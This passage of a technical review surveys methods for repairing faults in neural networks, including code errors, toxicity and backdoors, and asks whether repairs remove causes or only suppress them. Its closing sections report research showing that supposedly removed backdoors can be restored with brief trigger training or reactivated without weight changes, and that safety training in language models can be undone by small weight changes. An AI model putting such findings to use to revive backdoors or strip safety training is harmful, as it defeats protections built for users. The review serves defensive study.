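The researchers tested MINT on three models and three kinds of code. On shell commands, MINT raised the share of correct tokens from 62% to 86% for StarCoder2-3B and from 58% to 81% for CodeLlama-7B, changing one neuron per corrected token. The baseline, which doubles the activations of selected neurons, reached 65% and 62%, respectively. It was a weak comparison because the researchers had to adapt it from a method designed for a different type of model.

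The researchers tested each repair on the same prompt they had used to make it, so these percentages measure how well MINT can insert answers it has been given. Even on that prompt, a later repair sometimes broke a correct token. In one shell command, MINT corrected every wrong token, but the patched model then wrote "path_to" where it had written "path/to" during the repair.

### STAR combines a formula with gradients

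Trying out patches one neuron at a time is slow. In 2025 the same team proposed STAR, which changes many neurons together. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, describe these steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get activations and gradients. Score each neuron by the product of the two, as in MINT. The search can first be limited to the layers whose removal changes the loss most.
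2. Calculate the desired change s in the hidden state from the output matrix. Then find a weight change D that produces it, by solving aD = s, where a is the list of the neurons' activations.
3. Update the selected weights in up to ten small steps. The gradient determines whether each weight goes up or down, and D determines how far it moves.

For one failing token, the smallest solution in step 2 is D = aᵀs/(a·a), so the most active neurons change most. This has the same form as ROME's edit without C. Without C, this step doesn't protect the model's behavior on other text, so STAR relies on limiting which neurons change.

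The table shows the share of correct tokens on shell commands. MINT and the first version of STAR repaired failures one at a time, while plain gradient descent and the second version of STAR repaired several together.

| Model | Before | MINT | STAR, one by one | Gradient descent, together | STAR, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.7% | 65.7% | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.6% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.9% | 72.7% | 80.7% | 94.9% | 99.0% |
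| OpenCoder-8B | 54.6% | 67.5% | 92.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

STAR clearly outperformed gradient descent on CodeLlama-7B but not on OpenCoder-8B. Gradient descent was faster, taking 0.36 seconds per failure compared with 0.64 for STAR. Repairing failures together usually worked better than repairing them one by one, because successive patches interfered with each other. As with MINT, the researchers used the same prompts for repair and testing.

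A separate benchmark of 450 prompts gives better evidence. After each repair, the researchers measured the effect on nine prompts that needed the same correct token and 14 that needed different ones. A first score near 1 means that the repair strongly affected the related prompts, and a second score near 1 means that it left the unrelated ones alone:

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder2-7B | OpenCoder-8B |
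|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| STAR, very few neurons | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
| STAR | 0.93 / 0.11 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.89 |
| Gradient descent | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.90 / 0.53 |

In these results, patching a few neurons fixes the prompt the patch was made for but barely helps with similar ones. Changing more neurons helps with similar prompts but disturbs unrelated ones, especially in CodeLlama-7B. STAR balanced these effects better than gradient descent on two models and worse on OpenCoder-8B.

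However, MINT's scores here conflict with its earlier results. On the same benchmark, its effect on related prompts for CodeLlama-7B was 0.30 in the 2023 paper but 0.01 in the later test. The later test limited how far any method could move a weight, which may have left MINT's single-neuron patches with little effect. It is therefore too early to conclude that patches of this size cannot generalise.

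### IRepair trains one block at a time

IRepair deals with toxicity, and its smallest unit is a whole transformer block with tens of millions of weights. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, trained models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompts. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a few toxic continuations and calculate the gradient of their loss for every weight.
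2. Combine the gradients within each block into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and select the block with the largest.
3. Freeze all the other blocks and train the selected one on the non-toxic continuations.

The next step selects a block again, so the repair can move to other blocks as the worst ones improve. An optional loss term, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises changes to the model's original predictions for ordinary text.

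The strongest competitor on toxicity was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains all the weights to prefer the better continuation in each pair. The researchers tested every method on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. These are averages over two GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo, with between 0.8 and 1.6 billion weights:

| Method | Toxicity (0 to 100) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 43.6 | 17.1 |
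| Training all weights on non-toxic text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| The same, with the KL term | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with the KL term | 4.9 | 19.0 |

The version of IRepair with the KL term reduced toxicity by 88.7%, against 61.8% for DPO, and raised perplexity by 11%, against 20.3%. The headline figures, 43.6% more toxicity reduction than DPO and 46% less disruption, are the relative differences between these results.

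Reselecting the block to train at each step seemed to matter a great deal. When the researchers chose the most sensitive block once and trained only that one, average toxicity fell only to 28, even with the KL term. Training the least sensitive block at each step left toxicity at 43. But on GPT-Neo, both alternatives hardly changed perplexity or toxicity, so training may have stopped before it had much effect. On the larger GPT-2 model, a fixed block worked as well as a changing one. Each result comes from a single random seed.

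Repeated runs make IRepair's lead look less secure. Li and Wang (2025) retested the same methods using 50 toxic prompts in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*. On the larger GPT-2 model, IRepair with the KL term again did best, with a toxicity score of 10.5 compared with 27.0 for DPO. But DPO did best on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model that the original study did not include, scoring 12.2 compared with 18.8 for IRepair and 24.1 for IRepair with the KL term. The last score had a spread of about 11 points between runs, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

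### Which examples should guide the repair?

Li and Wang mainly studied whether a repair needs all its examples. They tried several ways of selecting half of the toxic and non-toxic pairs. Their own method, SAPS, groups similar texts and keeps those furthest from the centre of each group, on the theory that the model learns more from unusual cases.

The choice sometimes had a large effect. Training all the weights of the larger GPT-2 model on non-toxic text left toxicity at 10.8 with one selection and 27.7 with another. DPO was less sensitive to which pairs it was given, probably because it learns from the contrast within each pair.

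No selection method was best everywhere. For IRepair with the KL term on the larger GPT-2 model, using all the data scored 10.5, SAPS 17.4 and random selection 31.7 (lower is better). For plain IRepair on the smaller GPT-2 model, a method that spreads its choices evenly over different kinds of text scored 11.0, compared with 19.2 for all the data and 22.2 for SAPS. Some of these differences could be chance, since the spread between runs was around 10 points.

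Selection times are easier to compare. Random selection took a tenth of a second and SAPS a few seconds. One method, which first estimates how difficult each example is, took about 13,200 seconds to select the data, while a repair with the full dataset would have taken 4,500 seconds. An engineer could reasonably start with a random half of the data and use the time saved to repeat the repair and see how much the result varies.

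On the larger GPT-2 model, IRepair with the KL term produced no improvement when SAPS selected a tenth of the data, but about 80% of the full effect when it selected half.

### FORGE creates its own replacement answer

An engineer who has just discovered a fault may have only a few dozen examples, far fewer than IRepair needs. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, repair toxic continuations one token at a time:

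1. The model continues a prompt, always choosing the most likely token. A classifier scores the text after each token and stops at the first point where toxicity exceeds 0.1.
2. FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn. The one whose removal lowers the score most becomes the token to repair.
3. It tries the model's 30 most likely tokens in that position and scores the resulting texts. The likeliest acceptable token becomes the replacement, and the likeliest toxic ones become the tokens to suppress.
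4. An editing method changes the weights to favour the replacement.
5. The changed model continues the prompt again. If toxicity has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE undoes the edit and tries other tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the edit and looks for the next toxic token.

Step 3 supplies the old and new answers that factual editing needs. Hsu and colleagues could therefore use AlphaEdit's method for step 4, changing feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the model.

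Their other editing method changes the output matrix and comes with a proof. A token's score is w·h, where w is its row in the matrix and h is the hidden state. The edit has to satisfy

(w_replacement − w_toxic)·h ≥ 0.1

for each toxic token on the list. Similar constraints protect the model's top choices on 50 neutral prompts and at positions it has already repaired. Because no activation function follows the output matrix, all these constraints are linear in the weights, so standard software can solve them exactly, as it does for PRDNN.

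### What FORGE's check establishes

An edit that passes step 5 raises the classifier's toxicity score for one prompt by at most 0.02. The score does not have to fall, so 15 accepted edits, the maximum for each prompt, could in theory raise it by 0.3. The check also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, but many systems pick tokens partly at random. The check covers no other prompts, and a later edit for a different prompt could bring the toxicity back.

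The proof for the output matrix is stricter but narrower. It guarantees that the replacement scores higher than the listed toxic tokens at one position, provided the text before it stays the same. Hsu and colleagues added the check because the proof does not guarantee that the rest of the sentence is harmless. In GPT-2, the output matrix normally also converts input tokens into numbers, so an engineer has to separate the two uses before editing it. Otherwise the edit would also change h, and the proof would no longer hold.

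The check rarely changed the outcome. On GPT-2, nine of the 42 training prompts needed a repair, and FORGE accepted 16 of the 17 edits it tried.

Neither guarantee covers the prompts in the main test, which makes the results there more interesting. Hsu and colleagues used 1,886 new prompts that mention people's gender or sex. They compared FORGE with LoRA, a common method that trains a small added matrix, here attached to the output matrix. Each cell gives the reduction in toxicity, then the increase in perplexity:

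| Model | FORGE, feed-forward layers | FORGE, output matrix | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% / 3% | 71% / 7% | 68% / 27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 0.4% | 76% / 7% | 47% / 108% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% / 0.1% | 90% / 6% | 59% / 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% / 20% | 87% / 20% | 32% / 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94% / 11% | 76% / 12% | 19% / 188% |

FORGE did better than LoRA on every model, by both measures. Its results stayed stable once it had a modest number of examples, while LoRA's fluctuated as the number of examples grew. On GPT-2, FORGE's feed-forward version reduced the differences in toxicity between groups by 94%, compared with 74% for Attention Pruning, and raised perplexity less.

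A few repairs probably affect many new prompts because the edits are broad. They changed the edited matrices by 2% to 10% of their overall size, which is too much to describe as correcting a few isolated neurons. Making certain words less likely everywhere would lower the average toxicity, but it could also stop the model from using those words when it should, for example to quote an insult in a complaint. That loss would barely show up in perplexity measured on encyclopedia articles.

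The comparison with training all the weights exaggerates FORGE's advantage. Hsu and colleagues continued that training on a few dozen prompts until toxicity stopped improving, which raised perplexity by between about 400% and 30,000%. When they stopped earlier on GPT-2, training all the weights reduced the differences between groups by 83% and raised perplexity by 23%. FORGE's feed-forward version still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

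### Use in released models

None of these papers reports that a leading AI company has repaired a released model in this way. The largest models they tested, Llama 3 8B and OpenCoder-8B, had about 8 billion weights, and the largest in the toxicity experiments had about 3 billion. Imtiaz and colleagues say that IRepair's performance on much larger models still needs investigation. All these methods need access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot test them on commercial models whose weights are secret.

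## Does a repair reach the cause of a fault or only suppress it?

A successful patch shows that changing certain neurons or weights stops a fault from appearing, but not that they caused the fault or that the fault is gone.

Suppose an image classifier has a backdoor. The correct class usually outscores the attacker's class by 3, but the trigger activates a neuron that adds 5 to the score of the attacker's class. An engineer could set that neuron's output weight to zero, or adjust a different neuron to subtract 4 from the same score whenever the trigger appears. Both repairs stop the attack, and testing only the network's answers would not distinguish them. But the subtraction leaves the original connection in place, so later training that reduced the subtraction from 4 to 1 would make the trigger work again.

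### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the technique behind ROME's choice of layer, estimates which parts of a language model carry a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and store its internal values. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
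3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy the stored values back in at one token and a few neighbouring layers. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p normal − p noisy)

If copying the values back raises the probability to 0.4, the effect is 0.399/0.922 ≈ 0.43. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in the early and middle feed-forward layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

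An average can hide differences between facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many seemed to lie well outside the usual editing range, for example in layers 16 to 20. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

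The size of the tracing effect was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But the conclusion does not depend on ROME alone, as Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and ordinary training limited to one or five layers.

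They also tried erasing facts, which resembles repair more closely than inserting false ones does. Tracing was again almost no use for choosing the layer, even though knowing where a fact lies ought to help in erasing it. Tracing helped most when the edit copied its conditions, by training the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation, and the choice of layer was a much better guide.

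### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose that three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris". Tracing would point to the middle layer, but adding −7 in any of the three layers changes the lead from 6 to −1, so the model answers "Paris". If the −7 is added in the last layer, the middle layer still adds its 4.

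This is a hypothesis, and the example leaves out that later layers depend on what earlier ones give them. Swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so it is surprising that a fact can enter at so many points. Hase and colleagues leave this question to future work.

Tracing has still been useful for other choices. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's response to that token. Tracing gave less clear evidence about which component to change, because attention and feed-forward layers can both show large effects. Further editing experiments showed that the feed-forward layers were the better choice. Hase and colleagues add that testing the choice of token fact by fact, as they did for layers, would give stronger evidence.

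Their experiments covered short factual statements in two models, so other kinds of behaviour could be easier to locate.

### Does a successful edit reveal the location?

Many researchers pick a location in a network, edit it, and treat the change in behaviour as evidence that they picked the right location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads.

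They began with an existing method that trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed direction to those heads' outputs while the model writes. Editing the selected heads gave clearly better answers than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness.

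Wang and Veitch then kept the same heads but improved the edit by training it to favour true answers over false ones. The edit could act only through those heads. At the 16 selected heads, it worked about as well as training without that restriction, and at the random heads used before, it often worked just as well. They also drew 24 heads at random and edited them one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

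These edits are not entirely local. An edit changes only the chosen head's output, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, so it can use information from the others. The experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit does not prove that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

The same reasoning applies to the tests in which Arachne and CARE did better when changing selected weights or neurons than when changing random ones. Those tests kept the search method fixed, so they show that the selected parts were easier for that search to use. A stronger search might also succeed by changing random ones.

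### Is toxicity in a few neurons or many?

An engineer can hope to remove a behaviour by changing a few neurons only if a few neurons produce it. Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO, the preference training method compared with IRepair, makes text less toxic mainly by reducing the activations of a few "toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024).

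They first trained a probe to find a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to toxic text. They counted as toxic the 256 feed-forward neurons whose output weights pointed most nearly in that direction. In the original model, they then set only these neurons to their average activations after DPO, which shows how much of the improvement comes from them. A classifier scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 1:

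| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Four large groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The four groups in the last column contain more than half of all the feed-forward neurons, and in Llama-3.1-8B they contain about 239,000. Within these groups, DPO slightly lowers the activations of neurons that push towards toxicity and raises those of neurons that push away from it. The activations of the remaining neurons, almost half of the total, change in the opposite direction, so the reduction in toxicity is the net result of many small changes.

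Yang and colleagues imitated this without any training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity. All four models became no more toxic than after DPO, although their scores for continuing Wikipedia sentences fell by 5% to 13%. A method that searches only a dozen neurons could not find such a patch.

The experiment shows how DPO reduces toxicity, which may differ from how the model produces it. DPO penalises large changes to the model's predictions, so it might spread its corrections widely even if the fault were concentrated in a few neurons. The result for GPT-2 Medium is also partly consistent with the older explanation, since 256 neurons, about 0.3% of its feed-forward neurons, account for 24% of the reduction.

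Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for the source of toxicity more directly, by comparing five models' activations and gradients on toxic and neutral prompts. The strongest signals came from the first few feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5 and from early attention and feed-forward layers in TinyLlama, but from layers 19 to 23, near the end, in Llama-3.2-3B. In some passages Beniwal and Singh describe toxicity as localised, and in others as dispersed.

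Their measurements can't settle the question. In each layer, they count the tenth of neurons with the largest differences as toxic, so every layer has toxic neurons by definition. The differences also arise while the model reads a toxic prompt, so early layers may only be responding to the rude words in it, and other layers may be responsible for writing such words. Their 90 tests of suppression don't include a comparison with randomly chosen layers, which would have helped.

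Their edits show that a low toxicity score can be misleading. In TinyLlama, a mild edit to ten feed-forward layers reduced the share of outputs flagged by one safety classifier from 44.6% to 29.8%. A second classifier flagged only 4.4% before the edit. After a much stronger edit to Llama-3.2-3B, neither classifier flagged anything, but only because the model no longer produced coherent text. Its perplexity had risen from 22 to about 9,300.

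### A cause in the training data

Another view is that the cause of a fault lies in the training data, and the weights only record it. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, look for the training examples that led to a failure and then try to erase their influence. They define the harm done by a set of examples C as

r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D)

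Here D is the training data and F is the set of failing inputs with their correct labels. If the network would have given those labels a higher probability without C, then r is positive and C was harmful.

Retraining the network for every possible C would take far too long, so Tanno and colleagues reverse the calculation. They train the network a little further on the failing inputs, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to what it already knows, and check which training examples it now fits worse:

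r(z) = log p(z before) − log p(z after)

Suppose a training picture of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog". The network gives that label a probability of 0.8 before the extra training and 0.4 afterwards, so r = log(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.69 and the picture counts as harmful. For a correctly labelled picture whose label rises in probability from 0.7 to 0.9, r ≈ −0.25, so the network should keep it.

The method erases the harmful examples by adjusting the weights so that the network fits those examples worse, again with a penalty for changing important weights. The repair can affect any weight, so the engineer does not have to choose neurons.

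Tanno and colleagues tested the search for causes on small classifiers of digits and photographs, after swapping some training labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They used half of the resulting test failures to find harmful training examples and kept the other half for evaluation. Removing the harmful examples and training the network further on the rest corrected more of the held-out failures than removing examples chosen by rival methods, and did not reduce accuracy on the other test images.

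Some of the harmful examples had no obvious defects. On the digits, removing about 1,000 of the 3,000 training images corrected more failures than removing only those with swapped labels, so other examples must also have contributed to the failures. In another test, the researchers added random noise to some training images. Their method kept most of these images, rightly, because removing all of them hardly helped.

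This account is compatible with a fault in the weights, since wrong labels cause faults by changing the weights. An engineer who finds wrong labels can correct them before the next full retraining, so the fault does not return in the new network. But finding them requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished network rarely has. Removing examples also can't add pictures that the data lacked. Tanno and colleagues accept that failures can have other causes, such as training that settled on poor weights, and leave those out of their study.

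### Repairs on unseen failures

If a repair only memorised the right answers for its failing inputs, the same fault would persist on other inputs. Sohn and colleagues checked for this in the 2022 revision of Arachne, using half of each test set for the repair and the other half for evaluation. The table gives the repair rate for the most frequent confusion in each of three small classifiers:

| Images | Failures used in the repair | Unseen failures of the same kind |
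|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (cats labelled as dogs) | 83% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST (shirts labelled as T-shirts) | 75% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | 53% | 47% |

The patches generalise beyond the failures used to make them. For the ten most frequent confusions, the repair rate on unseen failures averaged 88% of the original rate on CIFAR-10 and 76% on Fashion-MNIST. On traffic signs the ratio varied widely because each confusion had fewer than 20 examples.

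In a comparison on five classifiers, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the unseen failures and Apricot corrected 10.2%. Most of this gap comes from the three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Apricot changed nothing on two of them. On the two non-CIFAR-10 classifiers, the methods usually performed about equally well. The comparison also does not suit Apricot, because it tests one type of misclassification at a time and Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy.

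A patch can generalise well without reaching the cause of a fault. A patch that made a classifier always answer "cat" would correct every cat previously labelled as a dog, seen or unseen, but it would also mislabel every dog. Arachne's patches for this confusion had a milder form of this effect, and lowered accuracy on dogs almost as much as they raised it on cats. The number of unseen failures a repair corrects is therefore informative only alongside the number of similar inputs the network newly gets wrong.

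### Do repaired faults return?

Many networks receive further training after a repair, for example to adapt them to a new task. Even a proof that covers a whole region of inputs applies only to the weights the engineer checked.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied a harmless ability, recognising place names. They took DistilBERT, a small language model trained to pick out names in text, and removed the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining the model for two passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915. The ability had partly moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had already responded to words with similar meanings.

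That recovery shows that other neurons can take over, but not that any trace of the ability survived. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model may have relearned the task. The selected neurons also may not have been essential. In DistilGPT2, a similar small model, removing a random half of the neurons did more damage than removing the selected half.

There is better evidence that part of a backdoor can survive repair. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers whose backdoors five existing methods had apparently removed, and restored the backdoors by briefly training the classifiers on data that included a few images with the trigger. The attack again succeeded on an average of about 82% of images for one leading method, which prunes the network, and about 85% for another,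 which retrains it.

Such training could in principle plant a new backdoor in any network, but classifiers that had never had a backdoor kept a low attack success rate after the same training. So did classifiers repaired by training on the real trigger with correct labels, which is possible only if the engineer knows the trigger. The other repairs, including one that used a reconstructed trigger as CARE does, had therefore left part of the backdoor in place. Min and colleagues did not test CARE or other methods that search for new weights. They also found a way to reactivate backdoors without changing the weights, so refusing further training would not be a complete defence.

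Unsafe behaviour in language models can return too. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a small share of the weights undid a model's safety training. They suspect, but do not test, that DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked" because it spreads its corrections so widely that a small disturbance almost anywhere could weaken them.

Min and colleagues attribute the return of backdoors to how little the repairs changed the weights. The repaired networks were still so close to the faulty ones that a small change in the weights restored the backdoor. Training on the real trigger had moved the network further away. They therefore designed a repair that pushes the weights further from the faulty network, and the attack success rate then stayed low after further training in a range of settings. This conflicts with methods such as PRDNN and SHARPEN, which try to keep weight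 changes small. If the explanation also holds for those methods, the patches that change the weights least may be the easiest to undo.
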